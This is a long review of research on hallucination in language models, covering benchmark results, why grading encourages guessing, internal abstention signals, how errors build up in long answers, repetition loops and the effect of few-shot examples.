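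A model that knows a lot can also have a low hallucination rate. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced its original test with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% and the highest overall score, 54. Smaller open-weight models seem to have improved too. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B scored −2 in December, while Qwen3.5 9B had scored −56 nine months earlier, on the easier version.

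Training appears to explain much of why larger models do not reliably hallucinate less. Xiaomi's original MiMo-V2-Flash had a hallucination rate of 91% and an accuracy of 25% with reasoning, and 75% and 15% without. An updated version from February 2026 had a hallucination rate of 48% and an accuracy of 20%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro have nearly the same accuracy, 56% and 55%, but hallucination rates of 91% and 50%.

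General ability does not bring the same benefit. *Qwen3.5 small models* (Artificial Analysis, March 2026) compared Qwen3.5 4B with its predecessor, Qwen3 4B. The new model scored 27 on a broad index of ability, up from 18, but its hallucination rate fell only from 84% to 80%, and its accuracy on AA-Omniscience barely changed.

### How training and grading encourage guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a student who guesses on a hard exam. They attribute this guessing to both the initial training on text and the tests developers use afterwards.

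Pretraining produces some false statements because many facts follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of new birthday questions will probably concern someone whose birthday never appeared. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model whose probabilities match its training text should give false answers at least about that often. A larger model trained on the same text would face the same limit unless it learned to decline to answer.

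Further training could teach a model to decline to answer when unsure, but most tests discourage this because they measure accuracy, which never penalises a guess. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for declining. The researchers also asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

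OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it gave far more wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test should state a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points. *Nature* published a revised version of the argument in May 2026, under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. At least one prominent ranking now penalises guesses. AA-Omniscience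 counts for 15% of Artificial Analysis' general index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

OpenAI's summary also disputes that only larger models can avoid hallucinating. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how reliable its answer is. The example fits subjects about which a model has no information, but most gaps in a small model's knowledge are less obvious. Such a model can usually produce a birthday or founding year in the right form, and often has some information about the person or museum in question, so it can always make a plausible guess. MiniCPM5-1B is evidence that a small model can recognise its limits, or at least act cautiously, but Gemma 3 4B almost never declines to answer,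 so small size alone doesn't produce this behaviour. The argument about grading describes an incentive to guess but doesn't measure how much of any model's guessing results from it.

### Impossible requests and invented packages

Stronger evidence that size helps with recognition comes from programming. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, September 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 270 requests that no program could satisfy. Some conflicted with a theorem or contained contradictory requirements, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly while using a fixed amount of memory. Others named something plausible that does not exist, such as a software package called dotenv-vault-lite. A language model graded the replies and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample.

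The table shows the share of all requests for which models wrote code with no basis in reality instead of pointing out the problem or giving another sound answer. Because the share is of all requests, it isn't the same measure as the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

| Type of request | Up to 7B | 14B to 32B | 80B and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible in theory | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Plausible but invented packages and features | 88% | 71% | 61% |
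| Invented JavaScript and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Typos, misplaced libraries and open tasks | 34% | 10% | 13% |
| All requests | 77% | 51% | 40% |

Larger models did much better on theoretical impossibilities but only somewhat better on inventions, probably because the two require different kinds of knowledge. A well-known theorem appears in many textbooks, and a model that has learned it can reject any request that conflicts with it. No text lists all the package names that don't exist. To reject an invented package, a model has to detect that the name is unfamiliar and treat that as evidence against it, since nothing else about a correctly spelled name in the usual pattern shows that it is invented. Across all the models, 94% of replies to requests for invented JavaScript packages treated the package as real, while only 14% of replies to requests with a misspelled package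 name were wrong. Inventions are also a security risk, because an attacker can publish malware under a name that models tend to accept.

The averages probably exaggerate the effect of size, because all four models of up to 7B date from 2023 or 2024, while most of the larger ones are from 2025 or 2026. Two comparisons within the same model family are fairer, and their results differ. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote baseless code for 69% of the requests and the 32B version for 37%. The 20B and 120B versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss both did so for 46%, and they also differed little on invented names. The gpt-oss models are mixture-of-experts models that activate similar numbers of parameters, 3.6B and 5.1B, which might explain why they behave alike. But Qwen3-Coder-Next, which activates only 3B of its 80B parameters, had the second-lowest rate, 27%. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model at 671B, had 53%.

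Lack of knowledge alone does not explain why models failed to decline. In 19% of the bad replies, a warning that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible was followed by the code anyway. The wording of the request also mattered. Models wrote baseless code for 43% of requests from someone learning the language and 64% of requests for an example in internal documentation. Only one of 1,547 replies to similar but solvable tasks was a wrongful refusal.

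### Unfamiliar people, places and works

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognize real subjects in *KGHaluBench*. They picked random people, companies, paintings and other items from Wikidata, and asked 25 models for a short overview of each that included three specific facts. Software first checked whether the overview resembled the subject's Wikipedia description, then checked the facts. Five open-weight models of 8B to 32B parameters described the wrong thing in an average of 55% of the replies that attempted an answer. Robertson and colleagues report 12% for the larger proprietary models.

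That comparison is a poor guide to the effect of size, because the developers keep the proprietary models' sizes secret and train them differently. The results for open-weight models are more useful. The last column below shows the share of subjects each model declined, out of those it either declined or mistook for something else. It is calculated from the published rates and assumes models declined only when they did not recognise the subject.

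| Model | Declined | Described the wrong thing | Declined, out of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 30% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 59% | 4% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 56% | 22% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6% | 25% | 20% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 39% | 14% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 7% | 85% |
| Kimi K2 (1,000B) | 1% | 24% | 2% |

The larger models generally described the wrong subject less often, as their greater knowledge would suggest, but how often models declined to answer did not change consistently with size. Kimi K2 almost never declined, although it had 125 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B. Among the Llama models, the 70B model declined least often, as it did on AA-Omniscience. Some of the figures are rough, because the automated check of whether a model had described the right subject matched human judgement only 79% of the time.

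### Signals inside the model

A model may guess even when its internal calculations contain signs that it should not. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how this happens in ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions had no known answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information.

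Nguyen and colleagues calculated a margin from a model's scores for possible first tokens. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin a refusal, such as "I don't know". The sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the model would answer (positive) or refuse (negative) 97.6% of the time.

If the margin is usually higher for answerable questions, the model has some information about which questions it can answer. The researchers measured this as the probability that a random answerable question has a higher margin than a random unanswerable one, where guessing would give 0.5. They also counted how often the sign of the margin led to the right decision.

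| Family | Sizes | Separation score | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4B → 9B | 0.73 → 0.80 | 66% → 70% |
| Gemma 3 | 4B → 12B | 0.72 → 0.85 | 64% → 77% |
| Llama 3 | 3B → 8B | 0.69 → 0.78 | 62% → 65% |
| Ministral 3 | 3B → 14B | 0.79 → 0.85 | 71% → 75% |
| Phi-4 | 4B → 14B | 0.78 → 0.83 | 71% → 71% |

The larger model in each family separated the questions better, but in Llama and Phi-4 this hardly improved decisions about whether to answer. A model can rank questions well but still have its cut-off for answering in the wrong place, so it answers too many or too few. This could help explain how a family's hallucination rate can stay flat or rise even though its larger models carry better information about which questions they can answer correctly.

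The margin is the sum of contributions from many small components of the network. By switching components on and off, Nguyen and colleagues found that typically only about 5% of them clearly influenced the decision. Components that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that push towards declining. The later signals often fail to reverse the lead that answering has already built up. Strengthening the declining components reduced unwarranted answers but did not eliminate them, even at 1,000 times the components' normal strength.

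The researchers then trained a very small network to make the decision from these components. It was right 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more than the models' own margins, and it cut refusals of answerable questions from 32% to 13%. The components therefore contained useful information that the models used poorly. However, unanswerable questions differ somewhat from questions about facts a model lacks, and Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions.

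### Earlier findings that larger models are less truthful

Some studies have even found that false statements become more common as models grow. The best known is TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021. Its 817 questions, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds, invite answers based on common misconceptions. People answered 94% of them truthfully, while the best model, a 175B version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully. Larger models generally did worse. The 6B-parameter GPT-J was 17% less truthful than a 125M model from the same family.

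Lin and colleagues explained this as imitation. If many people write that swallowed seeds grow in the stomach, a model that predicts text more accurately will repeat the claim more often. The same larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions, which supports the explanation. The design also favoured small models in two ways. Vague or irrelevant replies, which small models often gave, counted as truthful because they asserted nothing false. The researchers had also removed some questions that the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly, which made the set especially hard for that model.

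The trend soon reversed in other models. DeepMind's 280B Gopher scored far above chance on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, although its smaller versions had not. Meta reported in 2023 that 33% of the answers from Llama 2 7B, a base model, were both truthful and informative, compared with 50% for the 70B version. Requiring answers to be informative removes the advantage small models gain by saying nothing. Developers now seldom report TruthfulQA results. The questions have been online for five years, so a high score from a 2026 model could partly reflect memorised answers.

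Other tasks have shown the same reversal. In 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google tested PaLM models of up to 540B parameters on eleven tasks from a contest for problems on which larger models do worse. As size increased, performance on six of the tasks fell and then recovered, a pattern called *U-shaped scaling*. It kept falling on four and rose throughout on one. Wei and colleagues suggest that some tasks contain a simpler task that models can mistake for the real one. In their explanation, small models can do neither task, mid-sized models do the simpler one, and the largest models can tell which one they should do. A model below 10B could be on the falling part of such a curve, where added size lowers performance, even if much larger models recover.

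Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that larger and more extensively trained models gave more correct answers but also avoided fewer questions. They tested successive models from the GPT, Llama and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information, and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. For several instruction-tuned models, more than 60% of the questions they failed to answer correctly got a wrong answer rather than an avoidant one. Much of the avoidance by earlier models was of little use, since it included off-topic replies. Training a model to follow instructions removes such replies but replaces some of them with wrong answers.

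In recent results, the hallucination rate rises from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B and from Qwen3.5 27B to 397B-A17B, much as Zhou and colleagues would expect, but it falls from Gemma 3 4B to 27B. The low rates of the newest Gemini models show that greater knowledge and frequent refusals can coexist, so the pattern seems to come from how developers trained particular models.

In 2025, Zhang, Li and colleagues proposed a law of *knowledge overshadowing*, in which a common fact crowds out a similar but rarer one. For example, if the training text often mentions a man who won a certain prize and rarely mentions the only woman who did, a model asked for the woman may still name the man. The researchers trained small models on artificial text with controlled numbers of common and rare statements. The rate of such errors rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of each of the following: how much more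 often the common statement appeared, how long the statements' shared part was compared with the part that differed, and the size of the model. They attribute the effect of size to generalisation, because a larger model learns the common pattern more readily and may apply it where it does not belong.

This result can be consistent with the strong evidence that larger models recall rare facts better, because most rare facts don't closely resemble a common one. Even when they do, current models may do well if the prompt makes the difference plain. Dasu and colleagues included classic programming problems with a small change that made the textbook answer wrong, such as finding the largest sum in a list using only runs of even length. If the famous version overshadowed the altered one, models would give the textbook solution, but they produced baseless code for only 5% of these requests.

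## Accuracy and coherence over long answers

Most of the tests described so far require a single fact per answer. People also ask language models for biographies, explanations and reports, which can contain dozens of separate claims. A long answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Each mistake may also make the next more likely, because the model predicts every new token from all the text before it, including its own errors.

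### How errors add up

A long answer is unlikely to be entirely correct even if its mistakes don't affect one another. If each claim independently has probability p of being right, an answer with t claims has probability p^t of containing no errors. At 90% accuracy per claim, only 35% of answers with ten claims are free of errors. At 99%, 90% of ten-claim answers are free of errors, but an answer with 69 claims is as likely as not to contain one.

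This calculation assumes that p stays the same throughout the answer, but a false claim may lower p for later claims. Suppose an answer about a chemist wrongly gives her birthplace as Lyon. The model then continues a text about someone from Lyon, so it is more likely to write that she studied at the University of Lyon. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues named this effect *hallucination snowballing*. In their experiments, models defended early false claims that they could recognise as false in isolation.

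The clearest evidence that errors cause further errors comes from a task that requires no factual recall. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. To test the model on turn 100, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. They counted the answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

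Models became less accurate as the number of errors in earlier turns increased. Larger models did better when the earlier turns were all correct, and those with more than 200B parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100, but errors in the earlier turns still lowered their accuracy. Thinking before each answer removed this effect in Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their thinking did not refer back to those answers. For models without thinking, deleting the earlier turns helped, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

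How soon errors build up probably depends on how hard each step is. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Qwen3 models of 4B to 32B parameters kept a written counter that rose by one at each step, and the counter stayed accurate where a running total had failed.

### Error rates at the start and end of an answer

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how accuracy changes over the course of factual answers from 11 open-weight models. The models came from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families, had 0.6B to 32B parameters and were all run without thinking. They wrote biographies of 64 people (from the FActScore benchmark), answers on 401 general topics (LongFact++) and descriptions of 48 subjects from real chatbot conversations (WildHallucinations).

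A version of Anthropic's Claude split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence for each one. For WildHallucinations, it used a fixed set of web pages instead. Claims without support counted as errors, although some may have been true. Chakrabarti then fitted a curve to estimate the error rate at the start and end of a typical answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3. A 97% rise means the error rate nearly doubled.

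| Model | General topics: start | Rise by the end | Biographies: start | Rise by the end | Chatbot subjects: start | Rise by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63% | 14% | 97% | 2% | 89% | 3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 38% | 49% | 90% | 6% | 66% | 34% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27% | 87% | 67% | 39% | 59% | 40% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21% | 97% | 42% | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| Qwen3 14B | 19% | 82% | 16% | 127% | 54% | 31% |
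| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 153% | 14% | 230% | 45% | 90% |

Larger models start with far fewer errors, but their error rates rise by a larger proportion as an answer goes on. Chakrabarti concludes that larger models are less reliable, and reports that their decline within an answer is up to 39 times as large. That figure compares a 5.8% rise in the error rate for the 1.7B model on biographies with a 229.6% rise for the 32B model.

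The comparison is misleading because the smaller model's error rate is already almost as high as it can be. It starts at 90%, so it can rise by at most 11% in relative terms, while the 32B model's error rate starts at 14% and could rise sevenfold.

The error rates at the end of an answer measure the decline better. The next table shows them for general topics, along with two other measures, all calculated from Chakrabarti's results. The last column uses odds, the number of wrong claims for each right one, which have no upper limit.

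| Model | Errors at the start | Errors at the end | Rise in percentage points | Odds of an error multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63% | 72% | 8.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 38% | 57% | 18.6 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27% | 49% | 22.9 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21% | 42% | 20.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 19% | 34% | 15.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 28% | 17.0 | 3.1 |

On these topics, larger models are more accurate than smaller ones throughout the answer. The 32B model makes about as many errors at the end of an answer as the 4B model makes at the start. In percentage points, the decline in accuracy is steepest at 4B. Measured by the odds of an error, the decline tends to grow with model size, but it roughly doubles between 0.6B and 32B rather than growing 39-fold. The odds of an error also rise more in the larger models of the other two families, by a factor of 1.7 for Llama 1B and 2.5 for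 Llama 8B, and 1.7 for OLMo 7B and 3.0 for OLMo 32B.

Biographies show no such trend. The odds rise most in the 4B model among the Qwen3 models and in the 1B model among the Llama models, and less in OLMo 32B than in OLMo 7B. These estimates are rough because the sample includes only 64 people.

The strongest evidence for the headline claim comes from the chatbot subjects. At the start of an answer, the error rate falls from 89% for the 0.6B model to 45% for the 32B model. At the end, the implied rate falls only from 92% to 85%, so the larger model loses most of its lead. However, the sample is small (48 subjects), and the 14B model's implied rate at the end is much lower, at 70%. Over whole answers, the 32B model still had a lower error rate than the 0.6B model (63% against 84%).

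Larger models also tend to make more claims. The biographies averaged 4.5 claims from the 0.6B model and 7.9 from the 32B model, so an answer ends at roughly the fifth claim for the smaller model and the eighth for the larger one. Someone who wants only five claims could ask the larger model for a shorter answer and avoid some of the decline.

### What follows a false claim

Chakrabarti also compared claims that followed an unsupported claim with claims that followed a supported one. The table covers only answers that contained both kinds, which leaves out subjects that a model did not know at all.

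| Model | Errors after a supported claim | Errors after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 |
| Qwen3 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 |

The ratio of the error rate after an unsupported claim to the rate after a supported one rises steadily with model size, which Chakrabarti presents as evidence that errors compound faster in larger models. But this ratio is limited too, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The 0.6B model has an error rate of 74% after a supported claim, so its ratio could not be above 1.35. From 1.7B upwards, an unsupported claim adds about 20 percentage points to the next claim's error rate, regardless of model size. The 8B model has a lower error rate after an unsupported claim than the 0.6B model has after a supported one.

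These figures do not prove that one error causes the next, because neighbouring claims often concern the same part of a subject. A model that is accurate about an actor's films but not her childhood will make several errors in a row about her childhood, even if none of them influences the others.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested whether writing longer answers makes OpenAI's GPT-4o less accurate. The share of correct claims in its biographies fell from 94.5% in answers of about 100 words to 90.5% in answers of about 500. To see whether early errors were responsible, they put a false detail, such as a wrong date of birth, into the first sentence and let the model continue. Accuracy in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the rest of the biography was no less accurate than usual. However, a wrong profession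 might cause more later errors than a birth date that is off by a year, which has little bearing on the rest of a biography.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to *facts exhaustion*, in which a model uses its most reliable facts first and then fills the remaining space with less certain ones. When they asked for 400 words on one part of a person's life, the model's error rate was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher than when it wrote 200 words on each of two parts. The length of the preceding text hardly mattered in itself. A 200-word section on someone's career was about equally accurate whether it followed 100 or 400 words on another topic.

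Facts exhaustion could also explain why the decline looks steeper in larger models. A 0.6B model that knows almost nothing about a person has few reliable facts to use up, so its answer is poor from the start. A 32B model can begin with facts it knows well and only later reach those it knows poorly. Its error rate would then rise more than the smaller model's, even if no false claim caused another. Zhao and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, whose size is undisclosed, so their results do not show how much each cause contributes in small models.

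### Bias and risk

Chakrabarti's own explanation concerns how a model picks each token. It starts by comparing the model with a stronger one, usually the largest in the same family. For each token x that could come next, the disagreement between them is

δ(x) = log p(x) − log q(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives the token and q(x) is the probability that the stronger model gives it. A positive value means that the model overrates the token by the stronger model's standard. Squaring the disagreement and averaging it over the tokens the model might pick gives two parts:

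average of δ² = bias² + risk

*Bias*, the average of δ, measures how much the model overrates its own likely choices. *Risk*, the variance of δ, measures how much the disagreement varies across possible choices. When risk is high, the quality of the text depends heavily on which token is randomly selected.

For example, suppose a model assigns a probability of 50% each to 1921 and 1931 as the year a bridge opened, while the stronger model assigns them 80% and 20%. With natural logarithms, δ is −0.47 for 1921 and 0.92 for 1931. The average is 0.22, so bias² is 0.05. The variance, or risk, is 0.48, which is about nine-tenths of the total. If the model happens to pick 1931, that year becomes part of the text, and every later sentence has to follow from it.

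In the Qwen3 family, the amount of risk fell with model size, but bias fell faster. Risk's share of the total therefore rose from 31% at 1.7B to 49% at 14B.

The more useful finding for detecting errors is that, after a false claim begins, the model's uncertainty about the next token returns toward normal faster than risk does. Uncertainty jumps, then drops halfway back within one token, while risk takes three to five tokens to do the same. For a short stretch, the model is confident again while its disagreement with the stronger model remains uneven.

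Later errors in a series seem harder to catch. One common detection method, *semantic entropy*, samples several answers to the same prompt and treats disagreement in meaning as a sign of possible error. In Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a series. False claims that directly followed another were also nearly four times as common as first ones.

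Chakrabarti then tried reducing risk without changing bias. When the stronger model strongly favoured a token that the smaller one underrated, software adjusted the smaller model's probabilities to make the disagreement more even. In six models with 1B to 14B parameters, this cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Making the disagreement less even did not help the Qwen3 and OLMo models, so the benefit did not come just from changing the text.

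The experiment supports the view that unlucky choices of tokens cause many errors, including in small models. The size of the benefit is less certain, because Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results. The method also needs the stronger model to run alongside the smaller one, so it is a research tool and does not save memory.

A second version of the experiment changed only the text between two consecutive false claims, and prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. This result is harder to interpret because this version used only answers in which the second claim had been false, and some of those claims would probably have been true if the model had generated them again without the change.

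### Broken and repetitive text

A long answer can also stop making sense. In 2023, models with about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely write more than a few words of consistent English. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether such models were too small or their training text too varied. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a large collection of short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would know. Each prompt required three random words from a list of about 1,500, which kept the stories from being too alike. They then trained very small models on the stories alone.

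Researchers wrote about 50 story openings and had each model complete every one ten times. GPT-4 graded the completions out of ten.

| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Consistency with the opening | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on TinyStories | 1M | 6.1 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Trained on TinyStories | 2.5M | 7.2 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Trained on TinyStories | 8.3M | 7.7 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-2 small | 125M | 5.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
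| GPT-2 large | 774M | 6.4 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | 8.8 | 9.9 | 8.2 |

The 2.5M model scored higher than a version of GPT-2 about 300 times its size. The comparison favored GPT-2, because the researchers cut off its stories when it started repeating itself. In one test, the models continued a story in which a girl called Jane tastes her friend Tom's soup and makes a face. A 28M model trained on the stories wrote that Jane found the soup too bitter and Tom offered her bread and cheese. The 1.5B version of GPT-2 wrote that Tom told her soup should be "fresh like your daughter".

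Models could write grammatically at smaller sizes than they needed to keep a story consistent. When a girl in one story asked Alice and Jack their names, a 2.5M-parameter model wrote a grammatical reply in which Alice called herself Daisy, but a 33M-parameter model got both names right. Models with more layers were better at keeping track of the story, while knowledge of facts seemed to depend more on the network's width.

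The test favored the small models because it closely matched their training, and they would be useless for most other purposes. Still, the experiment shows that a model can be coherent while being far too small to hold much factual knowledge, so a small model's fluency is not evidence that its statements are true.

In general-purpose models, the most obvious breakdown is a loop. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) studies loops in *pruned* models, models made smaller by removing some of their parameters. The researchers gave a model a text that repeated the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" and recorded the probability of each token. Each repetition made the sentence more likely to appear again, until another was almost certain. A series of false claims creates the same kind of feedback, but the effect is much stronger in a loop because an exact copy is the easiest pattern to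 continue.

The causes of loops are still disputed. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two explanations: repetition in the training text, and the way trained networks process repeated patterns. It adds that earlier research had not measured how much a model's size contributes. *LoopGuard* (2026) reports that loops occur in models of many sizes. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which covers small models that read text from images, finds no single cause with a direct fix.

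*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) explains that larger models and better instruction data had made loops less severe, but the problem returned with models trained to think before answering. Their training text contains many cycles of checking and backtracking, which can turn into loops. Loops are a particular problem for small models, because long thinking is one of the main ways to make up for their size.

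A common remedy for repetition loops is a *repetition penalty*, a setting that lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used. It can damage text that needs repetition, such as computer code. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that a penalty of at least 1.15 reduced loops in several cases. At 1.30, however, an E4B model asked for a Rust program ran to the length limit in 22 of 30 attempts, and its code became increasingly broken. Its refusals also changed from "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". A 31B model did not have this problem with Rust, although the researchers expect that it could on other tasks.

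Repetition can also produce factual errors. In some loops in the same study, the model kept writing a numbered list but gave the same answer for several entries. The list still looks orderly, so a reader who checks only the first entry may miss the errors in the rest.

### Answers that vary between attempts

Some researchers use "incoherence" for something quite different, namely errors that change from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define it as

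error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Here bias is the difference between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. A model scores 0 if it always gives the same wrong answer and 1 if its errors are all due to chance.

The measure says nothing about how often a model is wrong, as a multiple-choice question shows. Suppose a model picks either the right option or one particular wrong option. Treating each answer as a list of ones and zeros, and using squared differences (one of the versions that Hägele and colleagues tested), gives these results:

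| Behaviour over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Right half of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Right nine times in ten | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

In this simple case, error-incoherence equals accuracy, so the most accurate model has the highest score. An increase in error-incoherence with model size may therefore be a side effect of improved accuracy, like the growing share of risk in Chakrabarti's results.

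Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32B parameters, with thinking enabled, on exam questions from MMLU. Each model answered each question 30 times, with ten different sets of examples in the prompt. The researchers grouped the questions by how long the 32B model thought about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On easy questions, their remaining errors were less variable. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. As models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions.

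In the Llama 3 family, error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions did not rise with model size. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that error-incoherence in the Gemma 3 models fell with size in four of the five question groups and rose only slightly in the hardest. RobertM also objects to the word "incoherence", because a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers replied that the term had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise.

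The length of a model's thinking predicted error-incoherence better than the model's size did. When Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, those with longer thinking varied more but were about as accurate as those with shorter thinking. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not establish how longer thinking is related to error-incoherence.

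Another experiment trained tiny models, from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to approach a target in a long series of small steps. Each step started from the result of the model's previous step. Larger models stayed on course for longer and finished closer to the target, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased. The smallest models had lower error-incoherence because they went off course and stalled, which made their errors more consistent.

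Asking a model the same question several times and combining its answers can reduce variance but not bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. This fits the modest gains that Yang and colleagues saw in small models when they took the most common of many answers.

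## What few-shot examples add to factual answers

A user who cannot run a larger model can still put a few solved examples before the question. These can raise accuracy by clarifying the task, showing the expected form of the answer, or making a stored fact easier to retrieve, but they do not add to the facts the model has stored.

### How examples change an answer

Suppose a base model is given only the question "What is the capital of Mongolia?" It might give a probability of 30% to an answer that begins with "Ulaanbaatar", 20% to "Darkhan", another Mongolian city, and 50% to other text, such as a second quiz question. After several examples of countries and their capitals, it might give 60% to Ulaanbaatar, 40% to Darkhan and almost nothing to other text. The model would then be right twice as often because it would almost always name a city, but the odds of Ulaanbaatar over Darkhan would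 still be three to two.

Examples improve recall only if they change which answer the model prefers, for instance by leading a model that had favoured Darkhan as Mongolia's capital to choose Ulaanbaatar. If the fact is in neither the model nor the prompt, examples only help the model format its guess correctly.

Examples can still improve guesses by showing what typical answers look like. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, asked models for the areas of places such as Lake Victoria. They took their five examples from across the range of areas, because examples of similar size could have biased the models towards that size.

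Examples can also show that an empty answer is allowed. In Khalil and Mourad's prompts asking where people had died, about a third of the examples had the answer "none" because the person was still alive. Across all question types, the base version of Gemma 3 27B correctly gave no answer to 89% of the questions that had none. The examples were not the only cause, since software also discarded answers that the model did not repeat often enough over many attempts. Detecting that a question has no answer is also a different task from detecting that one's own answer is unreliable.

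### GPT-3 and the benefit of size

The belief that examples help, and help larger models more, goes back to OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested eight versions of the model on three sets of closed-book questions. The table shows accuracy for five of those versions, with no examples and with 64.

| Size | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
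|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 4.2% → 7.0% | 0.6% → 1.7% | 1.8% → 5.5% |
| 1.3B | 19.7% → 32.1% | 4.4% → 9.7% | 4.6% → 19.6% |
| 6.7B | 38.7% → 51.6% | 5.8% → 17.0% | 7.7% → 27.7% |
| 13B | 41.8% → 57.5% | 7.8% → 21.0% | 8.2% → 33.5% |
| 175B | 64.3% → 71.2% | 14.6% → 29.9% | 14.4% → 41.5% |

On Natural Questions and WebQuestions, the gain from few-shot examples, in percentage points, grows with model size. On TriviaQA it peaks at 13B, and the 175B model gains only about half as much as the 6.7B model. Although the 175B model gains more points than the 6.7B model on Natural Questions, its score only doubles, while the 6.7B model's nearly triples.

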